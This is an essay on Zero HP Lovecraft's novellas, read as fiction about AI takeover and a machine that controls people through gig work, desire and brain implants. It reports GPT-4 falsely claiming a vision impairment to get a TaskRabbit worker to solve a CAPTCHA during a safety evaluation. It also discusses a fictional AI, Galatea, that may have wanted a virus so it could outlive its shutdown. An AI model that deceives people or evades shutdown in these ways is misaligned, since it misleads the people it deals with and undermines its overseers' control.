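# Zero HP Lovecraft's fiction about misaligned AI and machine takeover

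## The writer, the stories and how they reached readers

Zero HP Lovecraft is the pseudonym of an American writer of horror fiction about digital technology. Between 2018 and 2021 he published three long stories online, "The Gig Economy", "God-Shaped Hole" and "Don't Make Me Think". In them, people lose control of their work, their desires and finally their own thoughts to machines and the markets that run through them. He also posts on X, formerly Twitter, where his far-right politics have attracted some readers and repelled others. There is little serious writing about him, mostly a few reviews, blog posts and interviews, so it is easy to rely too heavily on any one of them. A character's beliefs are weak evidence of the writer's own, and a critic's theory of the stories is even weaker evidence of them.

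### The name and the account

The second half of the name comes from H. P. Lovecraft (1890–1937), the American author of "The Call of Cthulhu" and the central figure in cosmic horror. In cosmic horror, a person discovers forces that are indifferent to humanity and beyond its understanding, and the discovery matters more than the monsters. Salvator R. Tarnmoor, a pseudonymous poet and essayist, wrote in Athwart's *Dying for Love of Power* that such a plot is little more than the hero gradually finding an abyss under his feet.

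"Zero HP" is a gaming joke. HP, or hit points, measure how much damage a character can take, and a character with zero is usually dead. Tarnmoor takes the joke as a sign that the writer is a gamer who spends a lot of time online, and also as a warning that civilization has nearly run out of life. He also finds the German word *Kraft*, "power", in "Lovecraft", and takes the title of his review from it. This seems a stretch as a guess at what the writer intended, since the surname was borrowed from H. P. Lovecraft, but it fits Tarnmoor's view that the stories are about power.

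Zero HP Lovecraft borrows more than H. P. Lovecraft's name. "The Call of Cthulhu" opens with the thought that it is a mercy the human mind cannot connect everything it contains. Reviewing the first of the stories in *The Gig Economy* on davidyat.es, the blogger David Yates picked out a passage that reverses this opening by making the menace "the ability of the cloud to correlate its contents". This changes the source of the fear. Tarnmoor reads the older stories as horror about the limits of human reason, whereas in the newer ones reason has no such limits and builds the technology that destroys it.

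This helps explain why a style of horror from the 1920s suits stories about machines. An article in the magazine 421 on political readings of Lovecraft recommended his horror as a metaphor for the impersonal structures that govern people's lives, "external to human concerns, sometimes invisible, yet terrifyingly powerful". A labour market, for example, fits that description.

On X the writer posts as @0x49fa98. Programmers write "0x" before a hexadecimal number, and the six digits after it encode a colour with red 73, green 250 and blue 152, each out of 255. The colour is a fairly ordinary bright mint green, though Tarnmoor finds it repulsive and the interviewer in Countere's *King of the Weird* calls it heinous.

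In the interview, Zero HP Lovecraft gave two reasons for his anonymity, which seem to come from different times. At first he was following the habit of older internet forums, where everyone used a screen name and people thought it corny to connect it to a real one. He was using Twitter as "a confession box", did not think of himself as a writer and did not expect anyone to care who he was. Once he had an audience, anonymity became a form of protection. He quoted a saying that Twitter users choose a new "main character" every day, meaning someone everyone talks about. A person who never gave a real name can avoid becoming one. He had told a few people he trusted who he was, but he told Countere that he would have told nobody if he had known how things would turn out. He added that having a secret helps the writing.

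In the same interview, Zero HP Lovecraft said that he tends to avoid political labels but is "sort of comfortable" with neoreactionary, though he noted that some people consider that label dead. He placed himself "quite far to the right of most people" and described himself as generally pro-market. Neoreaction is an online political movement that began in the late 2000s and rejects democracy and egalitarianism. Its founding writer is Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug.

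The blogger Xenogothic, in *Neoreactionary Postmodernism* (2023), called Zero HP Lovecraft's account "a monstrous cesspit of racism and misogyny" and mentioned that its owner had blocked him years earlier. Tarnmoor, who is far more sympathetic, sees the pose of a "reactionary prophet" in the account but thinks the fiction undercuts it. The posts imply some hope that political struggle can achieve something. He finds little warrant for that hope in the stories, which persuade him much more than the posts do.

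### Some ideas behind the stories

Two terms from AI safety research help describe this fiction. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control over society that people cannot take back. Misalignment does not have to lead to takeover. If a company builds a recommendation system to keep people informed and it learns to keep them scrolling instead, the system is misaligned, but it has not taken over because the company can still switch it off.

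Control in Zero HP Lovecraft's stories spreads across apps, firms, crowds and things that may be demons. Some older and odder ideas fit the stories better than the picture of one machine with one goal, which is common in discussions of takeover.

One is accelerationism, a word with several uses, some of them left-wing. Here it means the British philosopher Nick Land's view that capitalism and technology form a process that drives itself and may outgrow humanity. In his view, this could happen without anyone designing a hostile machine. Firms compete, the winners automate, and the process continues whether or not it still serves people.

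A hyperstition is an idea that helps bring about what it describes. In a bank run, for example, people hear that the bank will fail and withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Martel (2021), in a University of Chicago dissertation on the concept, explains the word as a blend of "hyper" and "superstition" and applies it to the social processes by which a fiction makes itself real. The concept goes back to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, an experimental group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s to which Land belonged. Zoda (2021), in *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere*, used the unit's archives to explain how neoreactionaries circulate their ideas, and stressed myth's role in spreading far-right memes and accelerationist theory.

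In a footnote on "The Gig Economy", Tarnmoor summarises Land's picture as a superintelligence that reaches back from the future and uses capitalism to bring itself into existence. Hyperstition removes the need for literal time travel, because people who expect such a machine can invest on that expectation and end up building it.

"Egregore" is an occult term for a group mind that arises from many people's behaviour and then steers them. Believers mean a real spirit, but a sceptic can use the word for something like an online mob, whose members adjust what they say to suit it even though it has no leader or plan. Unlike a misaligned AI, an egregore was not built by anyone, so it has no maker whose intentions it could depart from, though the stories tend to blur this difference.

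### From a free blog to a leather-bound book

"The Gig Economy" appeared on a WordPress blog on 11 May 2018, judging by the date in the link the writer Matthew Loftus shared in Mere Orthodoxy's *The Gig Economy* (2018). It was still the blog's only post when Yates reviewed it on 22 May. "God-Shaped Hole" followed in 2019 and "Don't Make Me Think" in 2021, along with several shorter stories.

Tarnmoor and Countere's interviewer both call all three long works novellas. The writer has mentioned working on "my next novel", which suggests that he considers at least one earlier work a novel. The labels are loose, and descriptions of "God-Shaped Hole" as a novel refer to the same work.

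Unlike most online fiction, all three stories use the web in ways that a printed book would struggle to copy. Each starts from a recognisable kind of product (an app for odd jobs, a virtual reality headset, a brain implant). "The Gig Economy" includes screenshots of tweets and forum posts, "God-Shaped Hole" links to further fragments of its world, and "Don't Make Me Think" has a translation into emojis alongside its English. The writer usually drafts on his phone while out walking, but he told Countere that half the time the emoji-laden text would not load there, so he had to add the symbols on a laptop.

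The hardcover collection *They Had No Deepness of Earth*, published on 10 November 2021, was more of a collector's object than a way to reach readers. The title comes from the King James Bible's parable of the sower, in which seeds spring up fast on stony ground and then wither. The writer sold the book as an NFT (non-fungible token), a tradable record of ownership kept on a blockchain. According to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek, the seller was Canonic, a self-publishing platform built on the Bitcoin SV blockchain, and buyers received an ebook and a token to exchange for a leather copy. CoinGeek also offered, apparently in earnest, a glowing review that reads like a joke. It praised the stories for their message of inclusion and their author as his generation's "foremost empath".

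The first release was 200 copies. Five days after publication, the writer was referring people who had missed out to a few owners willing to resell. He told Countere that he had wanted to make "something precious and rare" and that a larger release would come later, but it is unclear whether it did. Tarnmoor doubted that the screenshots and links would work on paper, and suspected that owners would display the book rather than open it. Nearly all readers must have found the stories through the free online versions.

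The blog later moved to Substack, a newsletter service, as Yates noted in a footnote to his review. The two sites probably overlapped for a time. Reletter's *Zero HP Lovecraft*, a newsletter directory entry, dates the Substack to around 2020, but Tarnmoor still described the stories as posts on a WordPress blog in late 2021, and Countere's interviewer did the same after that.

By mid-2026 the newsletter had 38 issues, all free. The latest was an open letter to Kamala Harris voters, written after she lost the November 2024 election. The remark about a next novel comes from an essay written about a year before that letter. It is also unclear whether the novel has appeared, or whether any other new fiction came out in 2025 or 2026.

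### Who read "The Gig Economy"

Yates at first took the story for a flowery, rambling blog post. He warned that readers would normally discover it was fiction only when they searched for the forums and cryptocurrencies it mentions and found that some did not exist. A story like that works well when shared as a bare link, because people can open it without knowing what they are about to read.

Loftus passed it on in almost that form. On 14 June 2018 he posted one sentence on the website of Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, calling it "a wild short story", and then quoted its opening paragraphs, in which the narrator reports that some people online expect humanity to "discover or build a god" at the bottom of the internet. Within five weeks the story had reached a writer for a religious magazine and a blogger who knew financial-technology programmers well enough to complain that none of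 them talk like this, and neither presented it as a work of the far right.

Xenogothic recalled in 2023 that bloggers "still tentatively enthralled" by Land had praised the writer's first story almost universally. Xenogothic had forgotten the title, but it was almost certainly "The Gig Economy", which was for a while the only thing on the writer's blog. This is one person's memory after nearly five years, and "almost universally" may be an exaggeration. The claim is still believable, because these readers had long been preparing for such a story.

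Many of them had come to Lovecraft through Mark Fisher, the British critic who wrote the blog k-punk and had belonged to the same Warwick group as Land. In 2007 Fisher was involved in a conference on "Weird Realism" at Goldsmiths in London. In discussions around it, he argued that Lovecraft's modernism was reactionary yet infected by the avant-garde art it abhorred. Xenogothic concludes that the most reactionary elements in Lovecraft are tied to the most radical ones. Left-wing readers who had learned to take a racist horror writer seriously on those terms could read his namesake the same way, at least until the namesake's account on X made it harder. By 2023, Xenogothic wrote, few people on the left of that scene would admit to ever having been enthralled.

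His standing on the right grew. Tarnmoor called him the most important fiction writer on "Weird Right Twitter", the loose set of pseudonymous reactionary accounts around figures like Moldbug. He, Yarvin and two others also chose the contents of Passage Publishing's anthology *Passage Prize Volume I* from more than 2,000 submissions. By then people were paying attention to him as a figure in a literary and political scene, and it is hard to tell how much of the interest still came from the story.

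There is little sign that "The Gig Economy" also found readers among the rationalists, the online community around the forum LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, even though people there were arguing about AI takeover long before most of the public had heard of it. The essayist Gwern, whose work circulates widely in that community, keeps a long index of science fiction and writing about it, the *'Sci-Fi' directory*. Its contents list includes Alexander's "Sort By Controversial", also from 2018, and many other stories about minds and machines, but not "The Gig Economy". An omission from one reader's list proves very little.

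In his introduction to the essay that mentions his next novel, Zero HP Lovecraft compared the essay's format to Slate Star Codex. He evidently knew the blog, but the comparison doesn't show whether its readers knew him.

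## Control through paid tasks in "The Gig Economy"

"The Gig Economy" follows a young man who takes odd jobs from an app until he discovers that one of his employers isn't human. By then the job has changed him. He agrees to the work that ruins him because it pays, without anyone attacking or threatening him.

### The story

The narrator calls himself "a NEET living in my parents' basement" (NEET means "not in education, employment or training"). Online he pretends that he is only pretending to be one. In the opening paragraphs, which Loftus quoted in Mere Orthodoxy, he complains that the cyberpunk future has arrived and is dull. He says people had pictured themselves as virtual-reality pirates with samurai swords but became "pointless argument vegetables growing in walled gardens", a crop for ad-serving robots.

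In the same paragraphs, the narrator describes corporations as organisms that signal to one another through markets and use brands to enter human social life. Brands occupy places in people's "Dunbar rings", a reference to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who argued that a person can keep up only about 150 relationships, in circles of decreasing closeness. A brand in one of those circles may be taking the place of a friend. The narrator then imagines creatures deep in the internet that could devour or colonise people, and turns to the god that some people online expect to meet there. He says it would end scarcity and make people "fungible with capital", so that a person and a sum of money could stand in for each other, and he adds "Amen".

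The narrator earns money by doing whatever jobs an app sends him, according to Tarnmoor, who gives the fullest account of the plot. Sometimes he picks up an unmarked package and delivers it, and sometimes he only watches someone else do a similar errand. The app is modeled on TaskRabbit, where people hire strangers for chores. None of this seems to trouble him. In a line Yates quotes, he fulfils his contracts and goes back to reading Deleuze and Guattari, French philosophers of capitalism and desire, "by which I mean I play first person shooters" with the book open on another monitor.

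The narrator accepts a job as a subject in neurological experiments on "sensory refactorization". Refactoring code means reorganising its internal structure without changing what it does, and the experiment reorganises the narrator's perception. Tarnmoor quotes him saying that he has gained "all new senses, virtual senses", built on top of the old ones. In a passage in Yates that probably comes from the same part of the story, he feels "as if all capital and data had become extensions of my body". The narrator cites Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who noticed that people soon learn to control virtual bodies with the wrong number of limbs. The story supposes that the brain's map of the body, which is flexible enough to take in a limb that doesn't exist, could also take in the economy.

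Meanwhile he has become obsessed with rare books because they are permanent. Anyone can alter a digital record, so making one permanent takes clever engineering, such as a blockchain. In the world of "atoms and artifacts", he observes, permanence "is the default". His obsession becomes relevant to the experiment when he learns that the experiment came from what Tarnmoor calls "an entity not quite human", whose origin lies hidden in an ancient codex. Nobody has scanned the codex, so an online search would never have found it.

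The story then turns to myth. Its mystery involves Mammon, the New Testament's name for wealth, which later Christians turned into a demon, and the Tower of Babel, which people in Genesis try to build up to heaven until God confuses their language. It also involves a song. Whoever hears it becomes infinitely greedy and gradually loses the ability to speak, producing lines like "The figularshis morror. Mareath ame whicand to ide." The story closes with a long, raving monologue that ends with "The only way out is through!" Yates takes the monologue as a sign that the narrator has gone mad.

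### How the jobs add up to control

Tarnmoor doesn't report the entity announcing a plan, so readers can only infer its aim from what it does to people. The experiment gives the narrator something like a sense of smell for profit, and the song makes its hearers want profit without limit. If the entity wants anything, it seems to want people who respond to money as readily as a market does. Or it may want nothing and just spread, as a virus does.

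A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that releases money automatically once a stated condition is met. An employer who pays this way doesn't need a name, a face or a bank account, so a demon could hire people too.

Suppose such an employer wants a parcel moved across a city. The app offers one worker a fee to collect it from a locker and leave it at a shop, and offers another a smaller fee to stand across the street and confirm the delivery. The confirmation triggers both payments. The courier doesn't know what is in the parcel, and the watcher doesn't know why the delivery matters. If either told the police everything they knew, the police would learn almost nothing. The parcel and locker are invented for this example, but Tarnmoor describes both roles. The watcher's role is the cleverer invention because it replaces a human supervisor, who might notice that the errands form a strange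 pattern, with another worker on an errand.

The early jobs can pass as normal because a courier for any large delivery company knows about as little as these workers do. Dividing the work hides the employer from the workers, but it would be much less effective against a determined investigator. A real platform has owners, staff and records, and a court can order it to hand the records over.

The experiment works differently, because it changes the worker. The app offers the narrator a fee for what looks like a fairly ordinary study, and he agrees. He comes out perceiving money and data as part of himself. He had no reason to refuse at the start, since he didn't know who was asking, and by the time he finds out, the employer's interests feel like his own senses. Someone who has carried a suspicious package can regret it and stop, but it is much harder to see how someone could stop noticing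 profit after it has become a sense.

The song doesn't even need payment or consent. It also takes away the speech that victims could use to warn other people. Someone who can only say "mareath ame whicand" can't testify, organise a strike or explain to a friend why the song is dangerous, so the people who know most about the entity are the least able to do anything about it. Tarnmoor traces only the experiment to the inhuman employer, and ordinary customers may have sent the narrator all those packages. If so, the entity didn't have to build a workforce, because it found one already used to taking jobs from strangers without asking questions.

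Much of this odd mixture comes from *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel, which Tarnmoor identifies as the inspiration for the premise. Its hero is a hacker who delivers pizzas and sells scraps of information as a freelancer. He investigates a virus that goes back to ancient Sumer and the story of Babel. It spreads both as a drug and as an image on a screen, and it reduces people to babbling. Tarnmoor thinks Zero HP Lovecraft also followed Stephenson in using long explanatory passages, where the reader's exploration of an invented world takes the usual place of character and plot.

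The largest change from *Snow Crash* is in who is responsible. In that novel, a media tycoon uses the virus to control people, and the heroes defeat him with the help of an ancient text that works as an antidote. "The Gig Economy" keeps the babble and the freelance errands but replaces the tycoon with something inhuman, and Tarnmoor mentions no antidote.

### Is the employer an AI?

Much of the story fits the summary "an AI quietly takes over through gig platforms". The employer isn't human, and nothing suggests that it cares what happens to the people it hires. It can act through people because it can pay them, and it never has to fight anyone. People discussing AI takeover often ask how a program without a body could act in the physical world, and hiring someone is a simple answer that needs no robots.

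The entity in "The Gig Economy" may not be an AI. CoinGeek said the story is about the horror that technology can unleash when combined with capitalism and the internet, and didn't mention AI. Yates wrote of a "lurking menace" in technology that nobody can control or even understand. Tarnmoor comes closest to calling the entity an AI when he refers to "computer-gods", but he also traces its origin to a book older than any computer. An entity from an ancient codex, like an egregore, would not be a misaligned AI if nobody made it, and that may be the case here.

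The infection also fits awkwardly with a reading of the story as being about misaligned AI. A misaligned system that hires people would need only their labour, so it could leave them unchanged. In this story, changing the workers seems to be the purpose, or at least the main result. An older word for this is possession, and the reference to Mammon fairly strongly suggests that the writer had it in mind.

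Tarnmoor goes back further, tracing the babble of Mammon from Mesopotamian cuneiform through medieval copying rooms and Gutenberg's press to the internet. He treats money and language as two versions of the same thing. Money stands in for objects of value and words for what people sense, and each step makes it easier to lose touch with what is being represented. There is some evidence for this view, since most of the earliest Mesopotamian tablets are accounts of goods such as grain and livestock. But his claim that the first mass-produced object was a coin goes too far, because Mesopotamian workers were making crude moulded bowls in huge numbers more than two thousand years before coins existed. Archaeologists often think the bowls held workers' rations, which would support his larger point better than the coin does.

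On this reading, the takeover began about five thousand years ago, and the gig app is its latest tool. Tarnmoor finds no reason in the story to think the process could be reversed, so in that respect it counts as a takeover. Whether it is an AI takeover is ambiguous, because the voices on the web say in the opening paragraphs that humanity will "discover or build" its god. A god that people build would be an AI, but the codex suggests one that they discover, unless the entity is the future superintelligence of Nick Land's philosophy, in which case it could be both. It would be more accurate to say that something older than computers uses a gig platform to make people greedy, and that they lose first the wish to resist and then the words they would need to do it.

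### The screenshots and the prose

Tarnmoor estimates that about half of the text is straight narration and two fifths is documents the narrator comes across. The rest is screenshots of phone apps and of posts on sites such as 4chan, Reddit and Twitter, along with messages from the workplace chat program Slack. Some of these advance the plot, while others only show the setting.

Tarnmoor's explanation of the second kind is the best part of his discussion of the story. A novelist describes a room by picking out a few objects and putting them into words. But the background of this narrator's life already consists of words, and paraphrasing them starts to look evasive when anyone can paste in the original. Tarnmoor connects this with the narrator's love of rare books. Screenshots and old books both feel like hard evidence in a world where everything else keeps changing, but Tarnmoor thinks both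 disappoint, because the screenshot is entirely digital and the book was once the newest technology for turning experience into symbols. He associates the argument about books with the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan.

Screenshots are easy to fake, since anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before capturing it. A reader who trusts the images in "The Gig Economy" relies on fragments from sources that nobody can check, much as the narrator does when he accepts a job.

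Yates noted that the pictures of tweets appear at "probably-meaningful locations" and judged that most of them could be cut, though he found a couple quite poignant. Some of the screenshots are probably unnecessary. They realistically reproduce the clutter of what people read online, but that defense would excuse any amount of padding.

Yates praised the story most for its technical knowledge. He said it was the first horror story he had read about technology and the internet in which the author "actually knows what he's talking about" and gets the horror from the subject itself. He compared the effect to a picture made with DeepDream, a program that Google released in 2015. DeepDream takes a neural network trained to recognise things in photographs and alters a picture to strengthen whatever the network faintly detects, until eyes and dogs' faces appear in clouds. Yates can't look at one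 of these pictures for more than a minute without getting spooked. The comparison also fits the plot in a way he doesn't spell out, because after the experiment the narrator is roughly like that network, except that the pattern he finds everywhere is profit.

Yates also complained that the technical passages show off the author's learning more than they explain anything. One of his examples is the narrator's remark that deep learning systems are "just eyes that see hyperplanes of relatedness in high-dimensional vector spaces". The description is fair but compressed. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which acts as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Related inputs tend to end up near each other, and the network can sort them with flat boundaries called hyperplanes. Only readers who already know this will get anything out of the sentence.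 Yates allowed that it might be characterisation, since the narrator is the sort of person who would talk that way.

That excuse doesn't apply to his complaint about the voices. He counted two narrators and found that they and the people they quote all sound the same. Even two programmers chatting use words like "elanguescence", which means a gradual fading away. This is a bigger problem here than it would be in most stories, because the screenshots and documents are supposed to come from many different people. If everybody writes like one clever man on the internet, the evidence starts to look as if he wrote it all.

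Yates and Tarnmoor disagree most about the ending. Yates thinks the pace changes jarringly a little past the halfway point, and that the story then "descends into incoherence". He supposes it has some meaning, but calls it a giant rubber band ball "of tangled implication". Tarnmoor thinks the babble serves a purpose. He argues that people use language to communicate with themselves as well as with others, and that the new sense for profit has no place in ordinary language, so a pseudo-language has to take over. He compares it to the language of law, which underpins the whole economy and which hardly anyone but lawyers can read. The comparison is a little unfair, because legal language does have meaning and people can learn it.

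The babble looks more like the output of a simple computer program. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a line of text in which each letter was chosen at random, weighted by how often it follows the previous two letters in English. It begins "in no ist lat whey cratict". Like "The figularshis morror", it resembles English but has no meaning. It is not known whether Zero HP Lovecraft produced his line that way. If the resemblance is deliberate, the song leaves its victims talking like a machine that has counted the letters of human speech without understanding any of it.

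None of this refutes Yates's criticism, because a passage can be incomprehensible for a good reason and still be a chore to read. A story that depends on a hidden employer should probably give readers a clearer view of that employer than this one does. Yates admitted that he had the same problem with some of H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wondered whether the fault was his own, and thought "The Gig Economy" succeeded more often than it failed.

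### AI systems that hire people

Nearly five years after the story appeared, OpenAI described a test in which its new model GPT-4 got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, the platform that had inspired the fictional app. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was checking whether the model could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had set the task and helped the model, so it was not acting independently. The worker did question who the customer was, which Zero HP Lovecraft's narrator does not seem to do before he takes the job that changes him.

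By early 2026 people could sign up for such an arrangement. The education scholar Julian Vasquez Heilig wrote that on some websites an AI could already assign a person a job it couldn't do itself and then pay "without any human intervention". He called the gig economy of Uber and Lyft "just the rehearsal". Ravitch (2026), in *Julian Vasquez Heilig*, reposted the opening of his essay and wondered whether it was science fiction. Vasquez Heilig's claim that the websites make this possible doesn't show that AI systems hand out much work this way. Still, such a service openly offers humans for rent to machines, while the story's plot seemed to depend most on the employer staying hidden.

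Vasquez Heilig worries more about why people would accept such tasks. In Cloaking Inequity's *Rent-a-Human, When AI Becomes (Almost) Everyone’s Boss* (2026), he retells a plot that matches "Common People", a 2025 *Black Mirror* episode. A woman can stay alive only through a subscription service, and her husband pays for it by doing increasingly degrading and dangerous online tasks. Each task is voluntary, but he can't afford to refuse. The narrator of "The Gig Economy" is under much less pressure. He has his parents' basement, his games and his cryptocurrency, and would have been no worse off if he had turned down the experiment. A worker with a bill like the husband's might go through with the experiment even after finding out who was paying.

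## Control through desire and brain implants in the later stories

Tarnmoor thinks the three novellas tell one story. An intelligent, alienated young man lives surrounded by personal devices and tries to touch something real, out of curiosity, desire and rebelliousness. What he finds underneath drives him mad. Tarnmoor says the subject is roughly money in "The Gig Economy", sex in "God-Shaped Hole" and power in "Don't Make Me Think". The pattern fits the second novella fairly well and the third loosely.

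### The city behind the lenses

"God-Shaped Hole" consists of three letters from an unnamed man to a sex robot called Emily, a woman called Sophia and an AI called Galatea. Everyone in his city wears a "mask" of lenses on the eyes, earphones and a patch on the neck that picks up silent speech. The lenses redraw the real world instead of replacing it, though Tarnmoor describes the devices as virtual reality goggles. Software called Allegory can make a busy road look like a river and a train look like a flight of griffins.

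The mask also steers people. Human eyes move in quick jumps called saccades and take in very little during each jump. The lenses shift the picture slightly during these jumps, and the wearer's body corrects for the shift. He then walks in a curve while feeling he is going straight. Researchers from Stony Brook University, Nvidia and Adobe demonstrated a modest version of this in 2018, which let people explore a large virtual space inside a small room.

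A conspiracy theorist called CarlTheClassifier tests the steering with rocks. He throws one across an apparently empty field and it bounces back in midair, because the lenses are hiding a windowless metal building ten storeys high. He marks the spot, walks ten paces straight towards the building and drops a second marker. Then he goes back and throws a rock along the line between the markers, and it hits nothing. His path had bent away from the building, even though he had switched the steering off in his settings. Unlike the worker in "The Gig Economy", who could turn down a job, people steered this way can't refuse, because they don't know the building is there.

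People use this technology mostly for sex. The descriptions are long, explicit and partly meant to disgust. About half the recordings people share are pornographic, and a service called Pygmalion lets strangers operate each other's robots remotely. The narrator notices that it "promises sexual satisfaction but it profits from sexual frustration", since a satisfied customer would log off. Some apps condition their users to want new things, and another is advertised as a way to wean them off those desires.

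Before his date with Sophia, the narrator practises on a simulated copy of her, guided by an AI dating coach. The copy rejects him repeatedly until he subscribes to a second app that adjusts his voice and movements. He realises immediately that the copy was always going to reject him until he paid, and this realisation gives him confidence in the product. The apps do what the companies built them to do, so they aren't misaligned, at least from their owners' point of view.

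The images also change what people want from each other. Nearly every woman on the dating app has the same enormous eyes and narrow jaw, so Sophia, who uses no filter, seems both ugly and beautiful to the narrator. When they finally have sex without their masks, he finds a real woman uncanny compared with Emily, and then sees that Sophia is acting. Tarnmoor says the narrator can never find a desire for another person, only a desire for that person's desire. Tarnmoor traces the idea to Stendhal, Proust and the critic René Girard, and thinks the story adds to it by showing how the internet multiplies the images that feed this desire.

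The narrator's explanation of the lenses suggests how this might happen. Allegory relies on generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces images and another finds fault with them until the first becomes very good. He describes the two programs as a couple. The woman has grown up on fairy tales and objects to every story the man tells, so he keeps improving until he can turn anything into her ideal, and then a company installs a copy of him in everyone's phone. People in this city have spent their lives looking at pictures made to please a critic who always finds fault, and they have come to judge each other in much the same way.

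### Galatea

An AI called Galatea is responsible for the worst of what happens in "God-Shaped Hole", although Tarnmoor never mentions it. The company behind Pygmalion created Galatea to control sex robots. Earlier programs had only imitated pleasure. A technical paper included in the story argues that imitation will always disappoint, because people want a partner who is aroused by their desire. So the company gave Galatea desires of its own. Some of the paper's sentences come almost word for word from "Sexual Perversion", a 1969 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel.

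Galatea learned first by watching millions of couples on the platform and then by practising against itself. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned in the same two stages. The narrator suspects that the second stage made Galatea a monster, because an AI that no longer has human behaviour to copy can develop in "bizarre, inhuman" directions.

After Galatea's release, users began to suffer from "AI psychosis". They had similar nightmares about an abyss, believed their real bodies had extra limbs, or insisted that someone they loved had vanished from every record. The company shut Galatea down, and regulators required a coloured mark over every speaker to show whether a human was in control. By 2025, real journalists and psychiatrists were using the same phrase for delusions that develop during long conversations with chatbots. The extra limbs have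 no real counterpart, but a father in the story trusts his own memory over his chat logs, as a real patient might.

Galatea reappears through one of its users, a creature called Azathoth who was once a man. He thought pornography and equality had made the sexes so alike that real desire had died. For three years he asked Galatea for something that would make sex frightening and shameful again. Galatea could not harm other people, but it could hurt a partner who wanted to be hurt. He eventually got a sexually transmitted virus that rewrites its host's genes. Infected men grow extra heads, limbs and mouths. Women look unchanged but lose their inhibitions, so they spread the virus further. Azathoth is now five storeys tall and lives in a hidden temple. There, the narrator watches Sophia offer herself to him, declaring that nobody has forced her, and sees Azathoth eat her.

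The rule against harming others evidently didn't stop Galatea from giving one man a weapon that would harm everyone else. Azathoth wonders whether he outsmarted Galatea or whether she "long[ed] to be outsmarted." If he outsmarted it, the disaster is a case of misuse, because the machine gave a cruel man what he asked for. If Galatea wanted the virus, it was misaligned. It stood to gain from the virus because an infected body can run Galatea as a computer runs a program, which would let it survive being shut down.

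Much of this may not have happened. The narrator sees visions, and his last letter addresses a banned AI as his goddess, so he could be one more patient with AI psychosis. His best evidence is that Sophia told him to look up CarlTheClassifier, a name he had never heard, and Carl turned out to exist. Even if everything is true, Galatea has not taken over yet. Azathoth promises that all men will know his cult, but the cult still has to hide.

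### The borrowed quest and the links

The cult draws the narrator in with a book. His dating coach, which Galatea has apparently taken over, suggests that he and Sophia read *The Dream-Quest of Unknown Kadath* together. People in this world read books through the mask, so while the couple follow the plot past a fortune teller and up an enchanted river, real trains carry them to the temple.

In H. P. Lovecraft's short novel *The Dream-Quest of Unknown Kadath*, Randolph Carter dreams of a marvellous city at sunset and crosses the lands of dream to ask the gods for it. He learns that the city is made of his own memories of Boston and New England. A messenger of the gods tries to send him to Azathoth, a mindless horror at the centre of the universe, but Carter escapes by waking up. "God-Shaped Hole" keeps the city, many of the names and much of the language, but removes the escape. The nearest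 the narrator comes to waking is when he tears off his mask, and by then he is already inside the temple.

The temple comes from Jorge Luis Borges, the Argentine writer of stories about labyrinths and paradoxes. Like the ruined city in his story "The Immortal", it has circular rooms with nine doors, eight of which lead back to the same room. Borges's narrator feels that the city's mere existence contaminates the past and future, and Zero HP Lovecraft applies the same words to Azathoth.

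The phrase "God-shaped hole", often credited to Blaise Pascal, means a longing that only God can satisfy. Tarnmoor calls the title an obscene and blasphemous pun. In his reading, people want sex to mean something, that wish is itself partly sexual, and they get neither the contact nor the meaning. But the narrator does get something to worship in Galatea. His letter to it borrows the line "you have searched me and known me" from the Psalms, which is literally true of a program that studied millions of people having sex.

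The novella's links lead to invented advertisements and opinion columns, mixed with real articles. Tarnmoor compares reading it to the narrator's search. Each new tab seems to offer an explanation that will connect the images with the flesh, but none does, so the story seduces its readers and then leaves them without an answer.

Readers who commented under the novella were less sure that the links were worth the trouble. One tried to guess which articles were fictional and got several wrong, which suggests that the trick works. Another found the links a chore and thought they halved his enjoyment. He also complained that nobody reacts when the dating coach's mark changes from orange to red, which means a possible unsupervised AI. That may be a mistake, or the narrator may be adding the red marks as he writes his letters, now that he knows who was speaking. A third reader thought the society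 horrifying and the virus "equal parts boring and silly". The ordinary apps are the better part, and they seem more frightening than Azathoth because they need no conspiracy.

### Escape in "Don't Make Me Think"

The novella "Don't Make Me Think" shares its title with Steve Krug's 2000 handbook on web design, whose first rule is that a page should never make its users stop and puzzle. The novella extends this rule to the rest of life through brain implants modelled on those of Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Tarnmoor, who gives the fullest account of the plot, says the implants read minds and partly control them. They can make a brick of mealworms taste like a different three-star meal at every bite. Because the implants detect what their wearers are doing, a child immediately feels a reward for finishing his schoolwork or a punishment for breaking a minor rule, without anyone having to catch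 him.

The hero gets his implant at eleven and breaks out violently as a youth. He joins a gang of outlaws in the mountains, who name him Branch. They live by making "smart-drugs", illegal programs that give implant users intense pleasure. He wonders how such a trade can exist under total surveillance and decides that, most likely, "they let it happen and someone is profiting". Tarnmoor describes a loop in which every escape ends up strengthening the authorities.

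The loop could work because the outlaws can sell only to people with implants, and would lose their living if everybody had them removed. Their drugs also make an implant more enjoyable to own. The young men most likely to rebel leave for the mountains, where they fight other gangs instead of the state. The authorities would only have to leave this alone, not plan it. Tarnmoor adds that the outlaw can't imagine acting for any reason except pleasure or pain, which makes him as much a slave as the citizens he left behind.

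When a rival gang attacks, Branch commands the defence like a player in a strategy game, and his men let their implants override the instinct for self-preservation. Even a selfish man could have reason to agree to this. Suppose each man has a 90% chance of surviving if everyone holds the wall and a 50% chance if everyone runs. A man who runs while the others hold has a 95% chance, and a man who holds while the others run almost certainly dies. Each man is safer running whatever the others do, so without the implants they all run and about half of them die. If the implants make running impossible, they all hold and about 90% of them live.

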